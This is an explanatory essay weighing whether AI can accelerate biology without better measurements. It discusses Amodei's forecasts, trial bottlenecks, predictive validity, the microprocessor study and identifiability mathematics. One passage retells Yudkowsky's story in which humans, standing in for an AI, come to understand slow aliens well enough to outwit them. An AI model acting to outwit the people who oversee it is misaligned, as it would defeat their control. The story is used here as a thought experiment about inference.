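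Aevermann and colleagues also argue that RNA counts alone would not be enough at any scale, because a model built on any one type of measurement is inherently limited. Their plan includes mass spectrometry and imaging of living tissue alongside the half-billion sequenced cells.

Biohub's budget covers both approaches. In April Biohub said its $400 million would pay for producing data as well as inventing new technology, but the October announcement mentions only the technology, so the exact share for new instruments is unclear. Unlike Plesa, Biohub doesn't want to wait. It plans to collect as much data as it can with mature methods, use the models' failures to decide what to measure next, and develop better instruments in the meantime. This is sensible unless the new instruments show that the early data recorded the wrong things, which would mean much of the collection effort was wasted.

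The instruments Biohub has chosen would only partly meet Plesa's demands. Cryo-electron tomography shows the inside of a cell in near-atomic detail, but the cell must first be frozen. The planned microscopes would follow millions to billions of cells in living tissue. If they still rely on three or four fluorescent colours at a time, they will show many more cells but not many more of the molecules that control them.

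## The case that more intelligence can make up for missing measurements

Some of the most optimistic forecasts for biology come from people who agree that its data are poor. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, recalls collecting protein data that were noisy and didn't show which type of cell a protein came from or where in the cell it was. He still predicts that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

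### Returns to intelligence

Amodei wants people to ask how much being smarter would help with a task, and how soon. The answer depends on what else is scarce, just as an air force that is short of planes gains nothing from more pilots. Amodei's list of limiting factors includes the speed of the physical world, the need for data, systems too complex to predict, constraints that people impose, and the laws of physics.

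Amodei accepts that more intelligence doesn't help where raw data are missing, which is close to what Plesa says. But Amodei expects most of these limits to weaken over time as AI finds ways around them. For example, AI might develop a cell culture that answers a question that used to require live animals, or build the tool that collects the missing data.

The forecast depends on "powerful AI", which Amodei's 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* again defines as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The 5 to 10 years begin when such a system exists. Biologists often object that AI can analyse data but can't improve them. Amodei replies that powerful AI would be a "virtual biologist" that also designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents ways to measure things. Even so, he is very sceptical that it could produce 100 years of progress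 in one year, because experiments take time and researchers must repeat them to learn what nobody can deduce.

### What AI companies predict now

In September 2026 Amodei said AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years, Mion (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. Anthropic's model Claude had just found a molecular machine that may be a new way of editing genes. Sina's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026) reports that the prediction depends on researchers being able to apply AI at every stage of biomedical research and development.

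TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) reports that by November Amodei was telling potential investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". The predicted date has hardly changed since his 2024 essay, in which he imagined such results 7 to 12 years away. But he warned in the essay that its details would almost certainly prove wrong, and this time he was promoting a sale of shares.

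Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and the drug company Isomorphic Labs, also thinks AI can radically accelerate biology. In an announcement from Isomorphic Labs (2026), he says the company was founded on the belief that people could model biology "at the most fundamental molecular level". The company had just raised $5 billion, but its first drugs had not yet reached clinical trials, so it had no results in patients.

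Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that advanced AI may solve physics. OpenAI is more cautious about medicine, where it says discovery is slowing and AI is beginning to revive it. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects significant progress in biology and health within 12 to 18 months.

These forecasts combine three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that existing data contain far more information than people have extracted. The second is that a better mind would choose better experiments and so need fewer of them. The third is that AI will invent the missing instruments.

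### Getting more out of existing data

Better analysis can replace some measurement. Physics World reports that without machine learning, measurements of how the Higgs boson decays would have needed 15 to 125 percent more data to be equally sensitive. In the best case, machine learning improved sensitivity as much as collecting 2.25 times the data would have. That is a large gain when the data come from the Large Hadron Collider, but physicists still had to build the collider to have any data to analyze.

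Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, imagined much larger gains in the 2008 short story behind Rational Animations' *That Alien Message* (2024). In a world where one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, stars start to brighten or dim, one each second. The changes form a grid of about 4.2 million bits, which takes a month and a half to arrive. Researchers eventually work out that the grid shows objects in a universe with five dimensions of space. From later grids they infer that universe's physics, and they come to understand the aliens who sent the message well enough to outwit them. The last part takes three days for the aliens, who live much more slowly.

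In the story, the humans represent an AI and the aliens represent us. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam might think of general relativity by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

The mathematics behind this is sound. On average, one bit of data can rule out at most half of the possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Twenty bits are therefore enough, in principle, to pick out one possibility in a million, and no human scientist uses data nearly that efficiently. But Yudkowsky also points out that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. For example, if the enzyme that steers a neutrophil left no trace in the cell's RNA, no mind could identify it from RNA data alone.

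The researchers in the story also have unusually good data. Every grid shows the same universe, so evidence about its laws builds up. Records of a million neutrophils can similarly reveal a rule that all neutrophils follow, but not which side of one particular neutrophil has the active enzyme. If that cell's own record lets a model guess the side correctly 55 percent of the time, it supplies less than a hundredth of the one bit needed to determine the side.

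The laws are simple, too. The equations of general relativity fit on one line, so a mind that tries short explanations first will reach them fairly early. But a neutrophil is the product of billions of years of evolutionary accidents, and there may be no short description of how it works. Its genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits, more than a thousand times the length of the first alien message. Biologists have already read the genome and know the physics of molecules, so perhaps an infinitely fast computer could derive the rest, though it would still need to know the cell's starting state.

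Even Yudkowsky's geniuses needed more data. After years of work on the first grid, they had two rival theories and could reject one only when a second grid arrived ten years later. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has worked on AI at Amazon and Google Brain, objects more generally to imagined superintelligences that make impossible inferences from almost no data.

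*A conversation with Claude*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, suggests a more modest version of the claim. Human science looks for laws that people can write down briefly, and AI may be able to use patterns that are too complicated for that. Where data are sparse, though, the post's human author expects AI to struggle to offer more than conjectures and ideas for gathering more data.

If so, biologists may be wasting data by insisting on explanations they can understand. Medical progress hasn't sped up to match the fall in sequencing costs, so one could conclude that biologists should instead train models to control diseases without first explaining them. On this argument, control would improve predictably with scale, and the main constraint would be computing capacity. However, much of that capacity would have to be biological, such as cultured tissues and other stand-ins for patients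 that "compute" what a treatment does, so this approach would require a great many experiments.

### Choosing better experiments

Sam Rodriques's laboratory spent six months tracing a failure to a rubber gasket. Better-chosen experiments might have helped more than better analysis. Suppose the failing experiment differed from a working one in 64 ways, and exactly one of them caused the failure. Changing them one at a time could take 63 tests. Changing half of the remaining possible causes each time would take six, because 2^6 = 64. At a week per test, that's six weeks instead of more than a year. Somebody who knew which rubbers leach chemicals might have started with the gasket.

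In this case, intelligence could partly make up for a variable missing from every dataset, without a new instrument. But somebody still has to run the six tests, and each takes a week. McCarty called for faster experiments in response to Amodei's forecast. And if no available experiment can distinguish two possibilities, choosing experiments well won't help.

### Inventing the missing instruments

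In that situation, Amodei proposes inventing a new experiment. He estimates that biologists discover about one major, broadly useful tool a year for measuring living things or intervening in them, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. Examples include the gene editor CRISPR and optogenetics, which lets researchers control nerve cells with light. Amodei agrees with Plesa that tools matter enormously, but thinks a shortage of talented, creative researchers slows their discovery. With many more such researchers, he says, the rate of discovery could rise tenfold or more.

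Amodei's evidence is that a few people make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the projects were also small and poorly supported, so money can't have been the main reason they succeeded. Some discoveries could have come much earlier. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene editor. Since many such discoveries don't depend on one another, many AI systems could pursue them at once.

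This is suggestive, but repeated success can also come from a good laboratory and a reputation that attracts students and funding. The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because biologists in the 1980s saw only a strange pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA. Experiments didn't show that it was part of an immune system until 2007. Biologists therefore spent some of the 25 years finding out what CRISPR was, and it's hard to say how much of that work a cleverer person could have skipped.

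The forecast also depends on AI speeding up more than the invention of tools. If tools drive half of biology's progress and AI makes only that half ten times faster, the total rate rises 5.5 times (0.5 × 10 + 0.5). Five to ten years would then bring about 28 to 55 years of progress, short of the 50 to 100 in the forecast. Amodei thinks the other half will mostly speed up too, because the rest of biology and medicine follows from the tools. But somebody has to build each new instrument, test it and use it on real cells.

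### How much faster research could go

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) estimate that future AI could make cognitive tasks up to 100 times faster and physical tasks up to 25 times faster. Most of the 20 speedups they collected from 16 publications were either less than threefold or very large, and they based their estimates on the large ones. In one, an AI system took 8 minutes to write an encyclopedia-style article that takes human editors 10 to 40 hours. In another, an automated chemistry system ran 688 experiments in 8 days, about 40 times as fast as by hand.

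Hebenstreit and colleagues call their choices conservative, but they are conservative only compared with even larger reported figures. Most of the evidence comes from single tasks that suited automation, so the numbers are better read as possible upper limits than as forecasts for a typical laboratory.

The study calculates the length of a project as follows:

Total time = compressible time ÷ speedup + non-compressible time

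The worked example is a 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work, 9 months of laboratory work that machines can speed up, and 3 months of waiting for biological processes such as cell growth. At the maximum speedups of 100 times for cognitive work and 25 times for laboratory work, the project takes 24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months, which is ten times faster. Infinitely fast AI and robots would make it only twelve times faster, because the three months of waiting would remain. If waiting took 12 of the 36 months, no AI could make the project more than three times faster without reducing the wait.

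Eight senior biomedical researchers compared these estimates with projects they had led. All seven who answered about experiment design thought the estimated speedup was too high. Seven of the eight said the same about generating hypotheses, and seven about carrying out experiments. They found large speedups more believable for ethics approvals and writing papers. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit.

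Eight people is a tiny sample, and experienced researchers may underestimate how well a machine could do the creative parts of their jobs. Their doubts about carrying out experiments deserve more weight. One researcher needed blood samples from 200 people, and another studied an effect three months after a treatment, which nobody can observe sooner.

Hebenstreit and colleagues leave out the possibility of replacing experiments with simulation because they consider such changes too hard to predict. Their figures therefore apply to speeding up today's kinds of research, and are little help in judging whether AI could infer something that today's methods don't measure. Their example also doesn't account for AI needing fewer rounds of experiments, which would reduce both waiting time and work.

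Some of the longest waits are in clinical trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and small effects take huge studies to detect. His argument has some merit, since halving a drug's effect roughly quadruples the number of patients a trial needs. In a 2026 interview, he speculated that better drugs might shorten trials to one year. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress.

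## The case that the main limit lies in disease models, human trials and theory

Between 1950 and 2010 the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold, even though the tools improved enormously. In the 1980s and 1990s alone, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold, and DNA sequencing has become over a billion times faster since the 1970s. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, suspect the reason is that tests got somewhat worse at predicting what would help patients, even as companies got much better at testing large numbers of candidates. If so, large amounts of new cell data might do little for medicine.

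### How well a test predicts patients

Suppose a company wants a drug that calms overactive neutrophils. It tries thousands of chemicals on neutrophils in a dish and gives each a score, Y. Each chemical also has a true clinical value, R, which can be learned only from patients. In Scannell and Bosley's model, both quantities follow a normal distribution, and the correlation between them, ρ, is the test's predictive validity. The test ranks the chemicals perfectly if ρ is 1 and no better than chance if ρ is 0.

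Scannell and Bosley calculate what share of the chemicals that pass the test are good enough for patients. A simpler calculation shows the same effect. With Y and R both in standard deviations from their averages,

R = ρ × Y + error

where the error averages zero whatever the score. If the company picks the top scorer out of n chemicals, that chemical's expected true value is

E(R) = ρ × M(n)

where M(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. M is about 3.85 for 10,000 chemicals and 3.24 for 1,000. A test with a correlation of 0.5 and 10,000 chemicals therefore gives an expected value of about 1.93. A test with a correlation of 0.6 and 1,000 chemicals gives about 1.94, so a slightly better test makes up for a tenfold loss of throughput.

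Raising throughput helps so little because M grows very slowly with the number of chemicals, reaching only about 4.86 for a million. Going from 10,000 chemicals to a million raises the expected value from 1.93 to 2.43 when the correlation is 0.5, and from 0.39 to 0.49 when it is 0.1. Scannell and Bosley's full model behaves similarly. Over much of the range they tried, a change of 0.1 in the correlation mattered more than a tenfold change in throughput.

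This is a problem for virtual cells. A model that perfectly predicted the neutrophils in the dish would let the company test a billion chemicals on a computer. But its scores would match the dish's, so they would predict results in patients no better.

AI might do better by combining tests. If two tests each have a correlation of 0.5 with clinical value and their errors are unrelated, their average has a correlation of about 0.63. But Scannell and Bosley show that adding a second test can make decisions worse if its results match the first test's closely but match results in patients poorly. Two tests on the same cells in the same kind of dish probably share many errors.

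Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that tests have got worse because good disease models fall out of use. A model that predicts well how patients will respond leads to good drugs, and researchers then move on to diseases that still lack treatments, often because the models for those diseases are bad. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the validity of past models well enough to confirm it.

### The wait for an answer

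Osteoporosis, which weakens bones, has an unusually good disease model. Removing a rat's ovaries causes bone loss much like that after menopause, and the rats' responses to drugs predict women's responses well. Teslo reports that osteoporosis drugs succeed in 83.7 percent of Phase III trials, the large trials that come before approval, compared with 57.8 percent across all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

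Teslo's explanation is that fractures are fairly rare, so a trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Existing cheap osteoporosis drugs probably also deter companies. Either way, a good disease model wasn't enough. More broadly, Teslo argues that a better drug mainly improves a trial's chance of success and does less to shorten it.

Amodei's reply, that very effective drugs need smaller and shorter trials, is partly right. Suppose 2 percent of untreated patients break a bone each year, and a trial has 1,000 people in each group. After a year, the untreated group will have about 20 fractures. If the treated group has none, the drug clearly works, but if it has 13, the difference could easily be luck. Teslo concedes that trials sometimes stop early because a drug works overwhelmingly well. But however well the drug works, a one-year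 trial would miss a side effect that takes three years to appear.

Surrogate endpoints, biological markers that stand in for the outcome patients care about, can also shorten the wait. Regulators accept short-term surrogates in about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers but about half of those for solid tumours. According to a 2015 study that Teslo cites, blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment because their trials were shorter.

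AI could help find new surrogates, but Transformer calls this plan a bit circular, because the AI would have to learn from human trials run at today's pace. Even a validated marker can fail for a new type of drug, such as one that makes bones denser but more brittle. Not all the obstacles are scientific. An effort to get bone density accepted as an endpoint took 12 years, which Teslo blames on scattered trial data, weak funding incentives and a slow, opaque regulatory process.

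Old trials can partly solve this problem. Mahajan, in *AI After Drug Development*, describes how the company Artera AI used stored samples from completed prostate cancer trials to develop a test that predicts which patients will respond to a hormone-blocking treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the test. But Mahajan adds that such samples are often hard to get and that some no longer exist.

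Amodei wants regulators to be ready for treatments that "work really well out of the blue". Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) warns that companies will push for shorter or smaller trials, and argues that the FDA should not accept weaker evidence because discovery is faster. So far, there is little evidence on how AI-designed drugs perform in large trials. Santoro (2026) writes that 2026 is the first year a meaningful number of them reach Phase III.

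### Is this a demand for better measurement?

Poor predictive validity is in a sense a measurement problem. When researchers score chemicals in a dish of neutrophils, each score is a proxy for what the chemical would do in patients, and poor validity means the proxy is bad. Scannell and Bosley credit better measurement for some recent progress. They think drug approvals picked up from about 2012 because disease models became more valid for certain cancers and rare genetic diseases, and because molecular diagnostics helped match models to the right patients.

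But the most useful measurements may be those existing instruments can already make in patients. Teslo's *Clinic-in-the-Loop* gives the example of CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take a patient's T cells (a type of immune cell), engineer them to attack a cancer and put them back. Early versions killed tumour cells in the laboratory but had no lasting effect in patients. In small trials, researchers used PCR, a standard method for detecting DNA, to count the engineered cells in patients' blood, and found that the cells were present at first but soon dwindled.

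Immunologists already knew that T cells need a second signal to keep working, which the early designs didn't provide. When researchers added it, the cells multiplied more than a thousandfold in patients and lasted for months. Finding and fixing the problem took trials, an ordinary laboratory method and existing theory. Plesa's ideal instrument might have found the problem sooner, but only if somebody had used it on cells in a patient, because the same cells looked fine in a dish.

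Tests based on new instruments also have to be checked against results in patients. A company would need about 200 drugs with known results in both the test and patients to distinguish a correlation of 0.6 between the two from one of 0.5 with reasonable confidence. Scannell and Bosley estimate that around 1,000 drug molecules have been approved for all diseases combined. Companies can therefore rarely measure this difference for a single disease, although it matters a great deal in Scannell and Bosley's model. Better instruments can supply more promising tests, but human trials are still needed to find out which tests reliably predict results in patients.

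Mahajan earlier argued that laboratory innovations would lead the AI revolution in biology, but now thinks the most valuable work is in the clinic, because drug companies rarely lack ideas and testing each one is very expensive. If better patient selection cut the failure rate of cancer drugs from 95 to 70 percent, six times as many would succeed. Mahajan works for Noetik, a company trying to improve patient selection. This focus on the clinic is compatible with the demand for better measurement, since the dataset Mahajan most wants is a map of every protein in a tumour biopsy, which nobody can yet make at a useful scale.

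### The radio and the microprocessor

Other sceptics think biology's main problem is a lack of theory. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagines biologists trying to repair a transistor radio. They buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One biologist finds that removing a certain wire stops the music. The wire leads to an extendable antenna, which they name the Most Important Component. A rival laboratory discovers a Really Important Component that some radios need instead.

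Eventually the biologists have a catalogue of every part, every connection and the effect of removing each part, which lets them replace a burnt-out part. But if several parts are out of tune, nothing looks wrong, and the catalogue doesn't help. Lazebnik thinks an engineer could fix the radio because engineers have a standard, quantitative language for describing circuits, whereas biologists draw arrows between proteins. Such a language would also show biologists which quantities to measure.

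Lazebnik's radio example doesn't separate theory from measurement as cleanly as he suggests. The biologists catalogue the tunable parts without measuring their settings, and an engineer would probably want a meter as well as a diagram. Lazebnik's real radio stayed broken, partly because its circuit diagram had been lost.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, removed the shortage of measurements altogether. They took the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, and used a simulation that gives the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire. They ran the first moments of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analysed the chip as neuroscientists analyse brains:

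- **Wiring.** An algorithm sorted transistors into several types by their connections, although the chip has only one physical type.
- **Damage.** Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of 186 others stopped only one. A careless researcher might announce the discovery of a Donkey Kong transistor, but these transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which any game may use.
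- **Tuning.** Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it.
- **Rhythms.** Average activity in different regions of the chip oscillated much as brain signals do. The rhythms were by-products that revealed little about how information flowed.
- **Influence.** Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps predict another's future, found some real connections between regions and missed others.
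- **Overall patterns.** A method that reduced all the transistors' activity to six patterns picked up the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but not what the chip was computing.

An engineering student would explain that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers to circuits that add or store them. The student could add that those circuits are made of logic gates, and the gates of transistors. None of the analyses recovered this hierarchy. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) concludes that the analyses lacked a theory of which structures do what, rather than data.

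That conclusion is too strong. Jonas and Kording recorded everything that happened, but only while three games were starting up. They write that the damage experiments would have meant far more if they had also controlled exactly which code the chip was running. People who want more perturbations could therefore cite the study as support. Jonas and Kording also say that better theories and better analysis might have helped.

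### Whether prediction is enough

A doctor may not need to understand a cell if a model reliably predicts what each drug will do to it. Jonas and Kording's microprocessor simulator, for example, predicts every voltage from the wiring and a rule for how transistors behave, without identifying which transistors form an adder. If one transistor were faulty, someone could try all 3,510 possible repairs in the simulator and see which one got the game running again.

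But this works much less well when several things are wrong at once, as in Lazebnik's mistuned radio. There are more than four quadrillion ways to choose five transistors out of 3,510. If the game's sums were coming out wrong, for example, someone who understood the chip could narrow the search to the circuits that add numbers.

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 26 scientific problems, ten of them in neuroscience. The agents ran experiments in simulators or on computer models and proposed mechanisms to explain puzzling observations. The best agents scored 47.4 percent for predictive accuracy, almost as high as the 48.8 percent for mechanisms that human scientists had found. For yielding scientific insights, the best agent's mechanisms scored 42.4 percent, while the human scientists' mechanisms scored 69.7 percent.

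The comparison favours the humans, since some of the questions about insight came from human scientists' own findings. More worryingly, even the most careful agent proposed mechanisms that broke basic scientific constraints on 10 of the 26 problems. A model built on such a mechanism may predict well in familiar conditions but fail on a new drug.

AI can also analyse complete data much better than the methods of 2017 could. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) reports that AI agents turned the unlabelled wiring of chips into compact, readable descriptions for 17 of 21 pairings of an AI model with a circuit. A formal check proved that each description matched its circuit. An earlier version of the system handled a simplified Intel processor with 20,794 logic gates, considerably more than Jonas and Kording's chip had. *RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues,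 2026) reports that a different system recovered exact descriptions of all 30 circuits in a benchmark.

These results show that Jonas and Kording failed largely because of their analysis. But they don't show that theory is unnecessary, because the AI systems drew on a great deal of it. Tang and colleagues' system has tools that search for operations such as addition and multiplication, much as Jonas and Kording said they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. Nobody has a comparable list of the operations a neutrophil performs, or a formal check that would prove a description of one correct.

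Researchers are trying similar things on real brains. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes a system that builds predictive models of neurons in monkeys' visual areas and turns them into plain-language descriptions. But an accurate account of what makes a neuron fire may still give a misleading picture of its function, as it did for the transistors that seemed to respond to brightness.

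The chip results also depend on knowing what every gate does. When Efe and colleagues disguised the gates' functions in a circuit of just 43 gates, 379 interpretations remained possible after they used random simulations to rule out others. The AI also produced compact descriptions from some of the wrong interpretations, and had no way to confirm which interpretation was right.

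## When a hidden quantity can be calculated from measured ones

Serious optimists about AI think existing records contain traces of much that nobody recorded directly. Transformer's *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon* caricatures such optimism through an imaginary enthusiast, who expects superintelligent AI to need fewer measurements and to simulate the ones nobody could make. Hudson (2026), who runs a company that generates biological datasets, takes the opposite view in *Drug Discovery AI Has A Ground Truth Problem*, writing that better algorithms "cannot infer, with confidence, the biology we have never measured".

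People can sometimes, but not always, infer a quantity they have never measured. Astronomers calculated Neptune's position from its pull on Uranus before anyone had identified the planet. But if two neutrophils have identical records, no analysis of those records can tell the cells apart. Mathematicians have developed tests for whether a quantity can be inferred, and the answer depends on the quantity, the kind of data and what the analyst already knows.

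### The same counts from different rates

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would fix it to a single value. Let P(θ) be the distribution of data that a system would produce if the quantity had the value θ. The quantity is identifiable when no two values of θ give the same P(θ). If two values give the same distribution, no sample of any size can favour one over the other, whoever analyses it.

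Suppose neutrophils make RNA copies from a certain gene at an average rate of a per hour, and the copies decay at a rate g, so that each lasts 1/g hours on average. If production is random and steady, the number of copies per cell settles into a Poisson distribution with mean m = a/g:

P(n copies) = e^(−m) × mⁿ / n!

The mean is 10 both when a = 10 and g = 1 and when a = 100 and g = 10. In both cases 12.5 percent of cells contain exactly ten copies, and the percentages also match for every other number of copies. Counting RNA in a trillion cells would give a very precise value for a/g but no information about a or g separately.

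The difference matters because a cell that replaces its RNA ten times faster can respond to a signal much sooner. Researchers can reveal it by blocking production and measuring how fast the RNA disappears. The half-life is ln 2/g, which is 0.69 hours (about 42 minutes) in the slow case and 0.069 hours (about 4 minutes) in the fast one. Half an hour after the block, the average cell has about six copies left in the slow case and almost none in the fast one. Sequencing kills the cells, but it can still show this difference because the second measurement can use a fresh batch. So by perturbing cells, researchers can use an existing instrument to determine a quantity that no amount of observation with the same instrument would reveal.

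A chemical label can also distinguish the slow case from the fast one in a single snapshot. *A dynamical perspective* (Maizels, 2024) describes experiments in which cells take up 4-thiouridine, a modified RNA building block. A later chemical treatment makes the sequencing machine misread this block, which marks any RNA that the cell made after the label arrived. If the label arrives six minutes before sequencing, the average cell will contain about one marked copy in the slow case and more than six in the fast one. Laboratories can now label RNA this way in tens of thousands of cells per experiment.

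Cells also provide a rough label of their own. They make most RNA in a longer form and then cut pieces out of it, so an unusually large share of uncut RNA suggests that a gene's activity is rising. A technique called RNA velocity uses this signal, which is already present in many datasets. But Maizels reports that 20 to 40 percent of genes lack a significant uncut signal, and that many RNA velocity programs did poorly when researchers tested them against known biology.

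*Inferring gene regulation dynamics from static snapshots of gene expression variability* gives a similar mathematical result for two fluorescent proteins controlled by the same gene. If one protein takes longer than the other to start glowing, measuring both can reveal how the gene's activity changes over time. Roughly speaking, the slower protein averages that activity over a longer period. If the activity changes slowly, the two proteins will largely agree in each cell. If it fluctuates quickly, the slower protein will smooth out the fluctuations and the two will agree less. The variation across cells in a single snapshot therefore contains information about how quickly the gene's activity changes.

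Sometimes a single outside fact makes it possible to calculate a hidden quantity from measured ones. In *Trajectory inference from single-cell genomics data with a process time model*, Fang, Gorin and Pachter (2025) built a model that estimates how far each cell has progressed through a process, along with the rates at which the cell processes and destroys RNA. If all the rates increase and the timeline shortens in proportion, the model predicts the same RNA counts, so the counts alone can't determine the rates. But if the process is known to take 24 hours, as a cell cycle might, the rates can be calculated. The model also assumes how cells are distributed along the timeline. If that assumption were wrong, the rates would be wrong too, and the counts wouldn't show the error.

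### What snapshots leave open

Biologists often want to know more than a rate. They want to know which states a cell passes through and what it will become. Weinreb, Wolock and colleagues (2018), in *Fundamental limits on dynamic inference from single-cell snapshots*, start from an equation that keeps count of cells:

∂c/∂t = −∇·(cv) + Rc

Here c is the density of cells in each state, v is their average velocity from state to state, and R is the net rate at which cells enter or leave the population in that state, for instance by dividing or dying. The number of cells in a state can change only when cells move in or out of it, or enter or leave the population there. A perfect snapshot gives c, but many combinations of v and R are compatible with the same c.

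Suppose bone marrow contains equal numbers of cells in states P and Q. If new cells arrive in state P and mature ones leave from state Q, cells must be moving from P to Q. The direction must be reversed if cells arrive in Q and leave from P, but a snapshot of the marrow would look the same. Even if we know that a net 30 cells an hour move from P to Q, we can't tell whether 30 go forward and none go back, or 130 go forward and 100 go back. In the second case, the future of any one cell is much harder to predict.

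Cells may also move through a repeating cycle of states. A thousand cells spread evenly around the cycle look the same whether they are all moving clockwise, all moving anticlockwise or moving at random. Cells with identical RNA may also differ in something that sequencing doesn't detect, such as how they package their DNA, and this could send them to different fates.

Weinreb and colleagues then describe conditions under which only one set of dynamics fits the snapshot. Their method assumes that a cell's measured state contains everything relevant to its future, and that there are no cycles, so cells drift through their states like balls rolling down a landscape. It also needs estimates of where cells enter and leave, how randomly they move and how fast the population is changing.

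The method works well when its assumptions hold. In a test with 200 simulated cells, its predictions of each cell's fate and timing correlated with the true values at above 0.96. When its input estimates were wrong by a factor of five, it still put the cells in nearly the right order but predicted their fates less well. It failed on simulated cells whose genes oscillated before the cell committed to a fate, and was "entirely unable" to resolve which fate the uncommitted cells favoured.

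For 3,803 real blood-forming cells from mice, the predicted fates had a correlation of 0.91 with the results of earlier experiments. That figure excludes one cell type, for which the prediction disagreed with the original experiment but agreed with more recent ones. The correlation is high for predictions made from a snapshot, but the method also relied on published estimates of where cells entered and left.

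The method predicted well, but it assumes a landscape without cycles, which is unrealistic. Such a landscape implies that whenever one gene affects another, the second has an equal effect on the first. Real cells contain many feedback loops that break this rule, and Weinreb and colleagues call the method's success despite this a paradox. The unrealistic assumption is a reason for caution about using the method to choose drug targets, since a drug changes the relationships between genes. *Computational blueprints for cell fate programming* warns that trajectories inferred from snapshots don't predict how cells respond to perturbations.

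Richer data allow weaker assumptions. *Towards a mathematical theory of trajectory inference* (Lavenant et al., 2021) proves that snapshots at successive times are enough to recover the true trajectories for a certain class of random processes. The method in *Optimal transport analysis reveals trajectories in steady-state systems* (Zhang, Afanassiev and colleagues, 2021) can recover some oscillations if it also receives estimates of each cell's velocity, for example from labelled RNA.

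The remaining assumption is that RNA contains everything relevant to a cell's future. Weinreb and colleagues point out that this may be less extreme than it sounds, because a hidden property shows up in the RNA data if it changes the activity of even one measured gene. DNA packaging, for example, constantly affects which genes are active, so RNA counts may reflect it well. This is the optimists' best argument about cells, and it can be tested.

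Weinreb later gave blood-forming cells DNA barcodes that their descendants inherited, as he describes in *Inference of high-dimensional dynamics/Single-cell lineage tracing*. Researchers could then sequence some members of a cell family early and see what their relatives became. The study, published in 2020, found strong early biases toward particular fates that depended on properties that RNA sequencing did not detect. The optimists' argument is therefore only partly right for these cells, and researchers needed a new kind of measurement to discover this.

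### Learning about one variable by watching another

Following the same cell over time can reveal much more. A system is observable from a given measurement if following that measurement, and knowing the system's equations, is enough to work out every variable in it. Consider this pair of equations, in which a prime means a rate of change:

x1' = −x1 + x2

x2' = −x2

Let x2 be the activity of an enzyme in a neutrophil and x1 the amount of a glowing product that the enzyme makes. The enzyme's activity fades over time, and the product breaks down as new product forms. If only the product can be seen under a microscope, the enzyme's activity can still be calculated as x2 = x1' + x1, where x1' is the rate at which the amount of product changes. When there are three units of product and the amount is rising by two units per minute, the enzyme's activity must be five.

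The amount of product can't be calculated from measurements of the enzyme alone. A film of the enzyme shows the same fading curve whether the cell started with no product or a thousand units of it, because the amount of product, x1, doesn't appear in the equation for the enzyme, x2. A longer film or a more intelligent viewer wouldn't help, because the calculation depends on whether the hidden variable affects the measured one.

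The calculation also depends on knowing the equations. If the enzyme makes product at a rate b × x2 and nobody knows b, a viewer can calculate only b × x2 from the film of the product. The viewer could tell that the enzyme's activity had doubled, but not how high it was.

Plesa uses the voltage clamp to argue for new instruments, but it also relied on this type of inference. The current needed to hold a nerve cell's voltage steady indicates how many of its ion channels are open, much as how far a driver must press the accelerator to hold a constant speed indicates how steep the hill is. Hodgkin and Huxley worked out how the channels behaved without being able to see one. Their success supports both calculation and new instruments, because they calculated the hidden quantity but needed a new instrument to measure the current.

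*Observability of complex systems* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2013) shows how to choose which variables to measure in a system that has many. An arrow is drawn from one variable to another whenever the second appears in the first one's equation, because measuring the first then gives information about the second. Variables that can reach each other along the arrows form a group. Every group that no arrow enters from outside needs at least one sensor, because nothing else in the system carries information about it. In the enzyme example, the only arrow runs from the product to the enzyme, so the product needs the sensor.

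These sensors are always necessary, and Liu, Slotine and Barabási found that they were also sufficient in the biochemical reaction systems they studied. This weakens the case for measuring thousands of things at once in a living neutrophil, because the rest might be calculated from a few well-chosen sensors. But choosing the sensors requires a map of which variables affect which, calculating the rest requires the equations, and nobody has either for a whole neutrophil.

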